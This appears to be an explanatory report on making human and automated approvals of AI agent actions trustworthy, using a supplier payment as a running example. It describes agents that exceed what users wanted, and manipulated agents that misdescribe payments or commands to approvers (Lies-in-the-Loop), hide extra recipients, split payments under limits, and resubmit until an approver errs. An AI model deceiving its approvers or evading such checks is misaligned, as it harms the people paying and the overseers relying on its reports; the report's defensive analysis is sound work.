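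Long numbers can cause the opposite and more serious error, in which two different actions get the same digest. RFC 8785 relies on a number format that is exact only up to about 16 digits. It turns 9007199254740993 into 9007199254740992, for example, so two different account numbers stored as numbers could produce the same digest. RFC 8785 requires programs to store such values as text, and it warns that rounding also makes the format unsuitable for amounts of money. The sample descriptions above follow this advice.

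Text can also change, because some programs convert a value as soon as they read it, turning "055" into 55 and writing it back as "55". Rundgren and colleagues therefore require programs to keep the original text and convert only a copy. Most of these problems are avoided if a single system computes the digest and executes the action. They return when a bank or an auditor wants to check the digest with different software, so the company should test both programs on the same set of awkward values.

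### A signature over something the device does not show

A passkey signs the challenge but does not display it. The manager sees a web page, while her phone receives a digest that she couldn't interpret even if she saw it. An attacker who controls the page can show her the payment to Nordholm's real account while her phone signs the challenge for a payment to the fraudster's. All of the external system's checks then pass, because the signature is genuine and covers exactly the action that the system executes.

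ASU reduces this risk by having the gateway produce the page and denying the agent access to it. The proofs therefore have to assume that the page shows the action accurately. Schrock's draft similarly requires the signing software to create its display from the action description itself, but acknowledges that a valid signature does not prove that a person saw an accurate display.

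## Showing the approver what will happen

An approval tied to one exact action still fails if the manager read the agent's summary instead of the action. The agent might write "Pay Nordholm EUR 1,840 for invoice 2093" on her screen while requesting a payment to the fraudster's account. If she approves, tying her approval to that request ensures that the company pays an account she never saw.

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) discusses an attack on real approval screens called Lies-in-the-Loop, which the security company Checkmarx published in 2025. A manipulated coding agent describes a harmful command as harmless, or surrounds it with so much filler that the approver can't see the harmful part. The vendors Checkmarx informed considered the attack outside the threats they defend against.

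### From signatures to consent integrity

Digital signatures had the same problem long before agents did, because the program that displays a document can show something different from the data the signature covers. Security researchers call the requirement that the two match "what you see is what you sign." Banks and makers of hardware wallets (small devices that hold the keys to a cryptocurrency account) meet this requirement with a screen that receives the transaction details directly from a protected chip, so malicious software on the computer can't change the details shown.

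Weng, whose paper is a preprint, adapts this requirement to agents under the name consent integrity. It has four conditions:

- Truthful rendering: trusted software produces what the approver sees from the action itself, never from the agent's account of it.
- Faithfulness: the display includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go and what the action will destroy, even if the agent has disguised it.
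- A trusted path: the agent cannot write to, cover or answer the channel that carries the question and the reply.
- Binding to execution: no other action can run under the approval.

A handoff can meet the last two conditions if the external system contacts the manager directly and executes the action from its own stored description. To meet the first two, the handoff needs a trusted display. Software that the agent can't influence produces this view of the action from the action itself.

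Faithfulness is the hardest condition to meet, because no program can work out the effect of every possible action. Weng therefore proposes a weaker version. The display must show every relevant fact the software can extract and mark as uninspectable anything the software can't classify, so that a harmful action never appears safe. Neither version addresses whether the approver understands what she reads.

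### A trusted display for invoice 2093

For the fraudulent payment, the external system could build this card from its stored action description. The layout loosely follows the cards in ASU, the gateway by Kodathala and colleagues:

```
PAY EUR 1,840.00 to "Nordholm", account "55501235"
WARNING: first payment to this account

Payee       "Nordholm"
Account     "55501235"
Amount      "1840.00"  EUR
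Invoice     "2093"
Expires     7 October 2026, 15:30 UTC

Agent's explanation (UNVERIFIED, may be false)
"Regular payment to our usual supplier."
```

The warning is probably more useful than the account number, because few managers would notice that Nordholm's real account ends in 4 instead of 5. ASU checks whether each recipient or account is new, and a company could also show the account on file next to the requested one.

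ASU lists every recipient, account, web address and file path in the card's title, so the agent can't hide a second recipient in a minor field. It makes invisible characters visible and warns the approver when it shortens a very long value. It puts field names chosen by the agent in a separate part of the card, because an agent could otherwise name a field "Verified by the bank" and make it look like a statement from the gateway.

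Two different actions must also never produce the same approval card. Kodathala and colleagues tested a feature of MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, that lets a tool's server send the user a question. Payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical questions, and both went through after the user accepted. MCP's specification already includes an instruction to use a different mode for sensitive requests. In Google's payment protocol AP2, the sample card shows a name that the merchant chose, but the approval is tied to the merchant's ID, so two payees can look the same. Of the ten runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues audited, only OpenClaw supplied a card that exposes hidden characters and limits length.

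### Why shell commands are harder to show than payments

Coding agents often act through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. These actions are harder to show an approver than a payment, which has a few fields with plain meanings, because a short command can start a program of any size. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a preprint on agents and file systems, examined 290 reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of the reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

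To show the approver accurately what will happen, the system therefore has to work out what the command would do. Weng's prototype decodes disguised text, reads local scripts that the command would run, and tracks which files came from the internet. It can then warn that a command runs code fetched from the network, even if the command is unreadable. It asks for approval only if it finds a danger or can't inspect the action. A list of trusted tools largely determines which commands run without a prompt.

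Weng tested the prototype on two public collections that others compiled. One catalogs ways to misuse ordinary tools, and Weng produced 1,330 commands from it. The prototype let 10.0% of them pass without a warning or a prompt. The other contains 28,798 examples of normal use, and the prototype marked 87.0% of them as uninspectable.

Both figures result mainly from the list of trusted tools. Every misuse that passed silently used a tool on the list, and most of the normal commands marked uninspectable used a tool not on it. A shorter list would let fewer misuses through but interrupt people even more often. Better analysis can improve both figures somewhat. Weng reduced the silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0% by detecting more kinds of file access, but concludes that a checker that only examines commands from outside can't eliminate both problems.

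The 10.0% is too pessimistic in one way, because 85 of the 133 commands that passed wrote only to temporary or similar directories, and Weng counts 21 as real gaps in the analysis. The 90.0% that the prototype flagged overstates how much danger it could identify. It could name a specific danger in only 405 of those 1,197 commands, and for the other 792 it could report only that it was unable to inspect them. An approver who sees the same message on most normal commands will probably learn to ignore it.

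A company can avoid much of this difficulty by giving its agent narrow tools for high-risk actions. For example, a tool that can only make payments and accepts a fixed set of fields needs no such analysis.

### ASU's display tests

Kodathala and colleagues measured how much a trusted display helps when the agent lies, but their approvers were simple programs or language models, not people.

The test with simulated approvers used AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents in which attackers plant instructions. In 609 combinations of a task and an attack, the agent requested the attacker's action while claiming to carry out the user's task. One simulated approver compared what it was shown with the action that the task implied. When it was shown the agent's description, 54% of attacks succeeded. With ASU's card, 3% succeeded, and all of those were actions that the rules allowed without approval.

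That approver compares the whole card and never makes a mistake, so 0.03 is a best case. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever one appeared. For this approver the card made no difference, and the success rate stayed at 0.54 until Kodathala and colleagues removed the explanation, when it fell to 0.05. ASU hides the explanation until the approver opens it. For payments, a company could reasonably leave it out.

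Showing only part of the action also let more attacks succeed. With a third simulated approver, which sometimes misses changes, 20% of attacks succeeded when the display contained only the payee and amount, compared with 6% when it contained the full card. An approver who sees only the payee and amount can't notice an extra recipient or a changed message.

Showing the card on a phone gave no measurable advantage over showing the same card on the agent's own machine. The two set-ups differed in only 3 of 140 comparisons, all because of ASU's option to approve similar actions in advance. This result follows from the test design, since the attacker in these tests could not take over the machine's screen. If an attacker did take over the screen, a phone would still protect the approval. The phone also produces the signature that outsiders can check.

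The other negative result is that a compromised agent can keep asking until the approver makes a mistake. In the simulation, this always succeeded without limits on requests, and it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with ASU's limits. These allow one waiting request per session and six calls a minute, and they lock the agent out after three refusals. They reduce the number of attempts, but the approver can still make a mistake on each remaining one. The simulation assumed the error rates, so the percentages don't predict how often real managers would give in.

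### Showing what several steps add up to

An approval card can describe one action accurately and still omit what makes it wrong. Suppose a manager asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy every invoice row into a report file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The manager sees an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, but not the invoice rows that the earlier step put in the file.

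*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a display designed for such cases. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact pending action, and states their combined effect in a sentence, here that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that sentence. The display does not label the action as a violation, so the reviewer has to decide whether it is one.

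The preprint includes a study that divided 80 volunteers equally among four displays. Each volunteer decided on twelve requests, six of which broke the user's restrictions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
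| The arguments, the restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two displays, the log and the combined effect, contained the same facts and differed only in how they organized them. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the combined effect than with the log. But the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so organizing the facts may have had no effect. The combined effect also gave no visible help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

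Volunteers also took about twice as long with the better displays as with the short description, and they refused more legitimate requests. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which may have made the volunteers more suspicious than a manager who sees one bad invoice a year. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

A display like this needs a reliable record of where each piece of data came from. For invoice 2093, it might show that the agent took the account number from the invoice and not from the supplier record. In a separate test, the monitor by Hossain and colleagues detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported insufficient evidence for six. It detected 86.2% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 63.8% when part of the record was missing. If the monitor misses a violation, the summary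 may wrongly reassure the manager. Hossain and colleagues recommend a further study that uses deliberately false summaries to measure whether reviewers notice the errors.

### Approval fatigue

Even a good display doesn't help if the approver stops reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests they examine some requests.

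A controlled test by Anthropic gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it would measure. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue lowered the refusal rate, but even fresh testers usually approved the command. The testers were working on someone else's project in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own data.

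Code review shows a similar drift outside the laboratory. According to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), approval rates for changes written by coding agents rose by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot (241 reviewers) and 3.8 points for Devin (95 reviewers). The study also looked at how much effort reviewers put into comments, and concludes that habituation explains the rise better than reviewers learning that the agents' work was good. However, 35% of the reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points became stricter.

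Asking less often may not be enough to fix this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The descriptions of the actions were truthful and in plain language. The 34 people who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. For another 44 people, a model handled eight actions and left the other ten to them, including all seven that exceeded the task. They approved 46.1% of the seven, so fewer prompts did not make them stricter. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since most people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful.

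Too many prompts also lead people to switch them off. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had let the agent act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. An external system shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that the manager wants it to stop asking.

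*Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals by one person. A company could also measure the problem as Anthropic did, by occasionally sending its managers a false request that the external system will never execute. This would show how many bad payments they catch, which the approval rate doesn't measure.

### Automated approvers

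Since people miss so much, some companies have a language model review an agent's actions instead. In August 2026 Anthropic made this kind of review, called auto mode, the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools and edits within the project run without review. For everything else, a model makes a quick decision that errs toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

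The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own text so that the agent can't argue for an action, and withholds tool results because they may contain planted instructions. This applies the principle of the trusted display to a model, and it has the same drawback as withholding context from a person. If the agent names a job to delete, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

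The strongest evidence for automated approval is the same test with 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked six that auto mode allowed. Combining both would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify changing the default. The dangers in the test were also obvious, and may be easier for a model to catch than a plausible request with one wrong detail.

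A trusted display also helps when the approver is a model. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 language models 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's descriptions and 98% when they read ASU's cards. In one attack, the agent's email sent a report to the user's boss as instructed but included a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the card, which listed both recipients.

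The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the card, although they had refused none when shown the descriptions. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models cited placeholder text that the test had mistakenly left where a real message would have been. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. With the card, the models most often missed attacks that replaced one value with another plausible one, such as a changed account number, but they still caught 88% of them.

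Models do much worse when they have nothing definite to compare the action with. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed code that other models had written. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The models accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong version of the same work in only 4% to 19% of pairs. Checking whether a payment matches a purchase order is a much narrower task than judging whether a program is right, so a company can expect different error rates for each use.

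A model's apparent refusal can also be a failure to give a usable answer. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested reviewers on identical operations where only the user's permission differed. When asked for the decision in one way, a small model gave no usable answer for 117 to 124 of 160 inputs. A system that blocks the operation whenever this happens would look cautious in such a test, even though the model hadn't made a decision.

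For a handoff, the most relevant weakness is that models can misjudge consent. The reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user's request to tidy up a proposed code change did not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. The external system should therefore look up an approval in its own records rather than rely on a model to infer one from a conversation.

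Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The company's rules require a manager to approve invoice 2093, so a model's approval isn't enough. But a model could first check the payment against the purchase order and the supplier record, then refuse it or add a warning to the manager's card. If the model can only refuse or warn, its mistakes can delay a payment but can't authorize one. The manager may read less carefully if she knows a model has already checked the request, so the company should have the model in place when it sends its test requests.

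## Approvals given in advance, as limits, mandates or standing rules

If the manager has to approve every payment herself, the agent saves her little work. It also has to wait until she is available, which rules out tasks that depend on timing. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes Google's protocol for payments by agents (AP2), gives the example of buying shoes once their price drops below $100. The price may drop while the buyer is asleep and rise again before she can approve the purchase.

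A standing grant avoids this delay. The manager approves a class of actions once, within stated limits, and the external system checks each later request against those limits without asking her again.

Fewer requests might also help her notice the bad ones, but the evidence for this is thin. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who grew less careful with every request. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when every action needed approval, 62% when none did, and 31% when only amounts and new payees did. Most of the successful attacks in the last case came from actions that no longer needed approval, and the ranking depended on how quickly the simulated approver tired. The main reason to use a standing grant is therefore convenience, and the grant's safety depends on its limits.

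### A standing grant for Nordholm

In ASU, the gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues, an approver can tick "allow similar" when approving an action. The gateway then uses that action to build a grant for similar ones. Each field keeps its approved value unless the grant explicitly lets it vary within a bound. Only amounts and free text can vary, while recipients, accounts, web addresses and file paths always stay fixed. The grant also has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry.

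ASU limits each grant to one session, but a company could use the same form for a longer period. The manager might approve this one:

| Part of the grant | Value |
|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Pay Nordholm, account 55501234, in euros |
| Free fields | Amount, up to EUR 2,000 per payment; invoice number, up to 10 characters |
| Number of uses | 6 |
| Total | EUR 5,000 |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026 |

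The external system would handle four requests as follows. Between the third and the fourth, it would also make three payments of EUR 800 to Nordholm.

| Request | Already paid under the grant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EUR 1,840 to Nordholm for invoice 2093 | EUR 0 | Pay |
| EUR 600 to a different supplier | EUR 1,840 | Ask the manager, because the payee and account are fixed |
| EUR 2,400 to Nordholm | EUR 1,840 | Ask the manager, because the amount exceeds EUR 2,000 |
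| A fourth payment of EUR 800 to Nordholm | EUR 4,240 | Ask the manager, because the total would reach EUR 5,040 |

A request outside the grant may still be legitimate, so the system treats it like any other request and asks the manager.

### Why the external system keeps the running total

The external system can check the payee and the amount by comparing the request with the grant. To check the total, it also needs to know what it has already paid. If S is the sum paid so far, a the requested amount and T the total allowed, the condition is:

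S + a ≤ T

For the last request, 4,240 + 800 is more than 5,000. A system that checked only the grant and the request would allow EUR 800 every time until the six uses ran out or the grant expired.

The external system has to store S itself, because a manipulated agent could report that it has paid nothing. As with the record of used approvals, the system must check and update S in one indivisible step, and if there are two gateways, they must share one total.

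Kodathala and colleagues tested an agent that split a large payment into small ones. The attack succeeded every time until the gateway had a cumulative limit, which blocked every attempt. ASU's default limit applies to all of a user's actions except reading, so the agent can't avoid it by spreading payments over several grants. Once the agent exceeds five actions or $200 within ten minutes, the gateway requires a new approval even if a grant would cover the action.

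Changing a grant can also raise the total an agent may spend without anyone noticing. Dakota, a vendor whose software limits agents' spending, gives each payee a separate budget unless the rule also sets an overall ceiling. Without that ceiling, adding a payee would raise the total, although nobody had approved a higher amount. Dakota therefore requires a ceiling before anyone can add a payee or replace one with another, since a replacement also comes with an unspent budget.

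### What a grant leaves open

A planted instruction could still lead the agent to pay Nordholm up to EUR 5,000 in total for invoices that don't exist, but the money would go to a known supplier that can return it. If the grant didn't specify the account number, the money could go to a fraudster, so specifying it probably protects the company more than lowering the total would.

Free text is harder to limit than an amount. Suppose a grant lets the agent email Nordholm any message of up to 500 characters. The message could still reveal another supplier's prices, because a length limit doesn't restrict the content. ASU's proofs show that an action under a grant stays within the approved tool, recipient, amount and number of uses, but they don't cover free text.

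A grant also increases the damage one careless approval can do. In the ASU trials, one simulated approver approved 30% of requests without reading them. For this approver, the attack that tried to reach a new recipient succeeded in 30% of trials without the grant option and in 70% with it, because approving a bad grant also approved its later uses. These error rates are assumptions, but a real manager could make the same mistake. The approval card for a grant should therefore show the most the grant could cost, here EUR 5,000, alongside the first payment.

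### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

When the company pays Nordholm, its own external system can store and check the grant. But an online purchase involves a retailer, a payment service and the agent's provider, and none can see the others' records. AP2 gives them signed records, called mandates, that each can verify for itself.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two types of mandate. A Checkout Mandate authorizes the purchase of particular goods, and a Payment Mandate authorizes the payment for them. Either can be open, meaning it contains limits, or closed, meaning it covers one specific purchase. AP2's older documentation has an Intent Mandate and a Cart Mandate instead.

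| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Permitted merchants and items | The buyer | The merchant |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | One basket, which the merchant has also signed | The buyer if present, otherwise the agent | The merchant |
| Open Payment Mandate | Permitted payees, amounts, payment methods and dates | The buyer | The credential provider, the payment processor and, where there is one, the card network |
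| Closed Payment Mandate | One payee, amount and payment method | The buyer if present, otherwise the agent | The same companies as for the open Payment Mandate |

The credential provider is the service, such as a digital wallet, that releases the means of payment. If the buyer is present, she sees the final basket and signs both closed mandates, much as the manager signs one exact payment. In that case, no open mandates are needed.

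If the buyer will be absent, the purchase has more steps:

1. The agent drafts the limits. A "trusted surface," which is a display that may not involve a language model, shows them to the buyer. She confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the two open mandates for her. These name the agent's public key, so only the holder of the matching secret key can use them.
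2. The buyer leaves. The agent later assembles a basket, and the merchant signs it.
3. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for that basket.
4. The credential provider checks the closed Payment Mandate against the buyer's limits and releases a payment token.
5. The merchant confirms that the closed Checkout Mandate contains the digest of the basket it signed, and that the basket satisfies the buyer's limits. It then starts the payment with the token.
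6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If a check fails, the agent receives a receipt with an error. If the merchant isn't sure what the buyer wants, for instance because her request doesn't name a specific product, it can require her to come back and confirm.

AP2 could express most of the Nordholm grant. AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows limits on the payees, the amount of each payment, the number of uses and the total budget. The specification defines the amount range in whole cents, but its example has a maximum of 100.50. It gives no unit for the budget, where the example is 1000.00. A company that misread either unit could set a limit a hundred times too high. Nordholm would also have to support AP2 and sign a checkout for each invoice, which makes the protocol a better fit for shopping than for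 paying bills.

### Where AP2 still trusts the agent's side

In one variant of AP2, the agent's provider signs the mandates in the buyer's place after its software has obtained her consent, so the retailer has to trust the provider's record of what she approved. The trusted surface can be part of the agent's own application, as long as ordinary code runs it rather than the model. This stops a manipulated model from inventing a mandate, but might not stop an attacker who has taken over the whole application. A signature from a separate wallet on the buyer's phone is better evidence of her approval.

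AP2 also relies partly on the agent to prevent double spending, in which an agent uses one open mandate for two purchases at once. The agent must not present the mandate again until it receives a receipt rejecting the earlier attempt. The credential provider, the card network and the payment processor may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. Relying on the agent is odd because AP2's documentation treats every agent as a potential attacker. As a partial remedy, the documentation suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. A credential provider that always rejects overlaps would protect the buyer even if that code failed.

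### Tests of AP2's reference implementation

Kodathala and colleagues tested the limits in AP2's reference implementation, the sample code published with the specification. In their October 2026 results for version 0.2.0, the checks on each payment's amount, payee and currency stopped every attack aimed at them. An agent couldn't disguise a large payment by adding a second, negative amount, because a mandate has only one amount field. Giving another merchant a permitted merchant's name didn't redirect a payment, because the code compares merchant IDs. The agent also couldn't change a payee or currency fixed by the mandate.

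The remaining problems concern what AP2 leaves to the integrator, the company that builds the protocol into its product. The budget check doesn't store earlier payments, so the code that calls it must supply the amount already spent. If the integrator doesn't keep a running total, two payments that are each below the budget both pass, even if together they exceed it. The fourth payment of EUR 800 to Nordholm would go through in the same way. Under the specification, checking a budget requires a record of earlier spending, so the fault would lie with the integrator, not the signed mandate. The approval card that shows a name chosen by the merchant is also sample code for integrators to improve.

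The credential provider seems best placed to track total spending, because it sees each Payment Mandate before releasing any means of payment. But if a mandate permits cards from two providers, each sees only part of the spending. The buyer could avoid this by permitting a single payment method.

Kodathala and colleagues ran these tests on their own machines, not on a working payment service, so the results don't show how often integrators forget the total. There may be few services to examine so far, since Lumar, a vendor that tracks such standards, listed no verified production use of AP2 by outside companies as of 28 July 2026. Correct limits can also fail to match what the buyer wanted. Kodathala and colleagues cite an analysis of AP2 by Aviv and others, which argues that valid signatures don't guarantee a match.

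### Limits that the retailer cannot see

In his Fortune article, Luitel argues that a limit on a task is of little use if the company completing the purchase never receives that limit. His example is the shirt bought against the user's instructions.

Luitel sets out five conditions for holding someone accountable for such a purchase:

- A verifiable record connects the user's account, the agent and the task at a specific time.
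- The limits apply to that task, not just to the account in general.
- The records of all the companies involved can be linked to the same transaction.
- Someone checks the limits before each action.
- Any later change to the records can be detected.

In the shirt example, the provider would turn the user's words into a rule: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and give no other agent the power to buy. The user would approve this rule before the agent started. The provider would also keep the original words so that investigators could tell whether it had translated them correctly. At checkout, the retailer would compare the purchase with the rule and refuse the sale.

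AP2 largely meets these conditions. The buyer's signature ties her limits to the agent's key, digests link the purchase to the payment, and both the merchant and the payment companies check the limits before money moves. Luitel agrees that AP2 meets some of his conditions, but objects that it doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later. Both questions, along with dispute handling, are outside the specification's stated scope. According to AP2's documentation, the protocol supplies evidence that helps payment networks establish who is liable. This suggests that the designers left liability to the networks on purpose, though the documentation isn't a reply to Luitel.

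AP2 also wouldn't have stopped the shirt purchase by itself. The user had signed no mandate, so a retailer that required one would have refused the agent's order. But if the retailer still accepted an ordinary login and a saved card, the agent could have bought the shirt that way. The retailer would need complete mediation, meaning that agents would have no way to place an order without a mandate.

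One objection to Luitel's proposal is that a retailer that knows a buyer will pay up to $30 has a reason to charge $30. AP2 reduces this risk by having the agent reveal only the limits needed for a purchase. The price limit is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies, not the retailer. A retailer that processes its own payments might still see it.

Card networks are working on similar schemes. Kodathala and colleagues describe Mastercard's Verifiable Intent (2026) as recording what a user authorized in a chain of signed limits, much like AP2's open and closed mandates. A 2026 publication from Visa describes a scheme closer to approving single actions. If a request looks risky, the user receives a prompt through a separate channel and signs a summary of the request. This protects the user less if the summary leaves out important details.

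US standards may apply to companies before they apply to shoppers. Luitel reports that a February 2026 NIST draft on agent identity and permissions starts with agents that operate inside an organization and, for now, leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. The company that pays Nordholm has the easier problem because the system that holds its grant also releases the money.

### How tight should the limits be?

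Very tight limits can prevent an agent from doing legitimate work. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) measured this in *AID-Guard*, a preprint on a protocol that ties each approval to at most one effect. They gave the protocol a manifest, or list of approved tool calls, for each task. The strict version fixed every argument and allowed each call once. Two language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 Max, worked through tasks from AgentDojo, the collection that Kodathala and colleagues also used.

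| Model | Harmless tasks completed without protection | Completed with the strict manifest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41 of 48 | 20 of 48 | −43.8 percentage points |
| Qwen3 Max | 42 of 48 | 25 of 48 | −35.4 percentage points |

With the strict manifest, 38 runs failed that had succeeded without protection. In 33 of them, the agent used an approved tool with different arguments from those on the list. This might happen if an agent worded an email differently from the reference answer.

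Tong and colleagues then compared the strict manifest with two looser ones in a new run. Both looser manifests let the agent fill in certain fields itself, such as text it had to produce, and make narrower queries than the approved ones. One still allowed each call only once, and the other allowed it three times.

| Model | Strict, one use | Looser, one use | Looser, three uses |
|---|---|---|---|
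| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 48 | 14 of 48 | 22 of 48 |
| Qwen3 Max | 17 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

Most of the improvement came with the extra uses, while the looser fields added only one or two tasks. But the same strict manifest had allowed eight more tasks per model in the first run than in this one, a difference almost as large as the gain of nine or ten tasks from the loosest manifest. The models' provider offered no way to fix the random choices behind their output, and Tong and colleagues warn against treating the gain as causal. Both models did improve by a similar amount, which makes it more likely that some of the gain is real.

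No attack achieved its goal in 864 episodes with planted instructions, 288 for each of the three manifests. But in the earlier run without protection, only 8 of 288 attacks had succeeded, seven of them with Qwen3 Max. At that rate, about 24 of the 864 would have succeeded, so the manifests probably blocked some attacks, and none succeeded even under the loosest manifest.

The sample can't show that the loosest manifest is as safe as the strict one. Even if its 288 episodes were independent, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of about 1%. The episodes also repeated a small set of tasks and attacks, which weakens the evidence. On the DeepSeek tasks, a method that only marks untrusted text for the model also allowed no successful attacks in 144 episodes, and it preserved 41 of the 48 harmless tasks.

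In a harder test, Tong and colleagues submitted 44 harmful sequences of actions directly, as a fully compromised agent would. AID-Guard blocked all 44 and allowed 44 matching legitimate ones. They don't report this result separately for the looser manifests, where an attacker would have more room to choose harmful values.

The manifests also came from AgentDojo's correct answers, so the study doesn't test whether people can write good limits in advance. The manager doesn't know next month's invoice number or amount when she approves the Nordholm grant, and a manifest that fixed both would block every new invoice. She has to estimate how much the amounts will vary, and her estimate determines how often the system interrupts her and how much a manipulated agent could spend.

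## Checking that the approval still holds when the action is carried out

An approval can be genuine and match the payment exactly but still be out of date. Suppose the manager approves invoice 2093 at 10:00 and the external system verifies her approval at 10:03. At 10:04 she learns that the goods are faulty and withdraws it. If the system relies on its 10:03 check and pays at 10:05, it makes a payment she no longer approves.

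Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) covers agents that check something with one tool call and rely on the result in a later one. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) covers a shorter gap, within a single step of a browser agent, when the page changes after the agent picks a target but before it acts. In both cases, the check must still hold at the commit point, the last moment when the system can stop the action from taking effect. For invoice 2093, this is when the external system sends the payment instruction to the bank.

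### Why checking the invoice does not reveal a withdrawn approval

Many systems detect changes by giving each record a version number and accepting a write only if the number is the one the writer last saw. The preprint *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives an example where this check fails. An agent prepares to release some software, and the owner then revokes the only approval for the release. The software, its destination and its specification stay the same, so the version check passes and the agent releases the software without permission.

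If the manager withdraws her approval of invoice 2093, she changes an entry in the approval service. The invoice, the supplier record and the digest of the payment stay the same, and her signature still verifies. The external system can therefore detect the withdrawal only by looking up the approval in that service.

The approval can also stay valid after a fact it relied on has changed. If Nordholm changes banks after the manager approves, the action description still contains the old account number, and the money may go to a closed account. If the old number belonged to a fraudster and the company has just corrected the supplier record, the money may still go to the fraudster and never be recovered.

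An approval can become invalid because other actions continue while the approver is deciding. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 of its 10 budget credits for the day when a transfer of 1 credit goes to a person for approval. While she decides, another transfer of 1 credit goes through from a different account. If she now approves the first transfer, the team will have spent 11 credits. A system that checks only for conflicting changes to the two accounts would miss the problem, because the transfers conflict only through the budget. Peng and Wu call this a stale approval. They propose that the system either reserve the credit while she decides or check the budget again when she answers. Reserving the credit may block a more urgent payment, and checking again may lead the system to reject a transfer she has just approved.

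### One justification that meets every condition

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. At the commit point, at least one justification for the action must meet five conditions.

| Part of the justification | Condition at the commit point | Invoice 2093 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | An approval is in force and names the whole effect | The manager has not withdrawn her approval |
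| Premises | The facts behind the approval are still true | Nordholm's supplier record is still at the version she relied on |
| Dependencies | Every step that had to come first has finished | The warehouse has confirmed delivery |
| Binding | The request is the exact effect that the grant names | The payment matches the approved description |
| Eligibility | The route that the request took is still open | Nobody has canceled this batch of payments |

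Each fact must come from the source responsible for it, such as the approval service for the grant and the purchasing system for the supplier record. The agent may pass on reference numbers but cannot supply the facts. A standing grant can meet the first condition if the approval service uses it to derive an approval for this exact payment.

In slightly simplified notation, the rule is:

```
Authorized(σ, c) = there is a J in C such that

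   Complete(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J)
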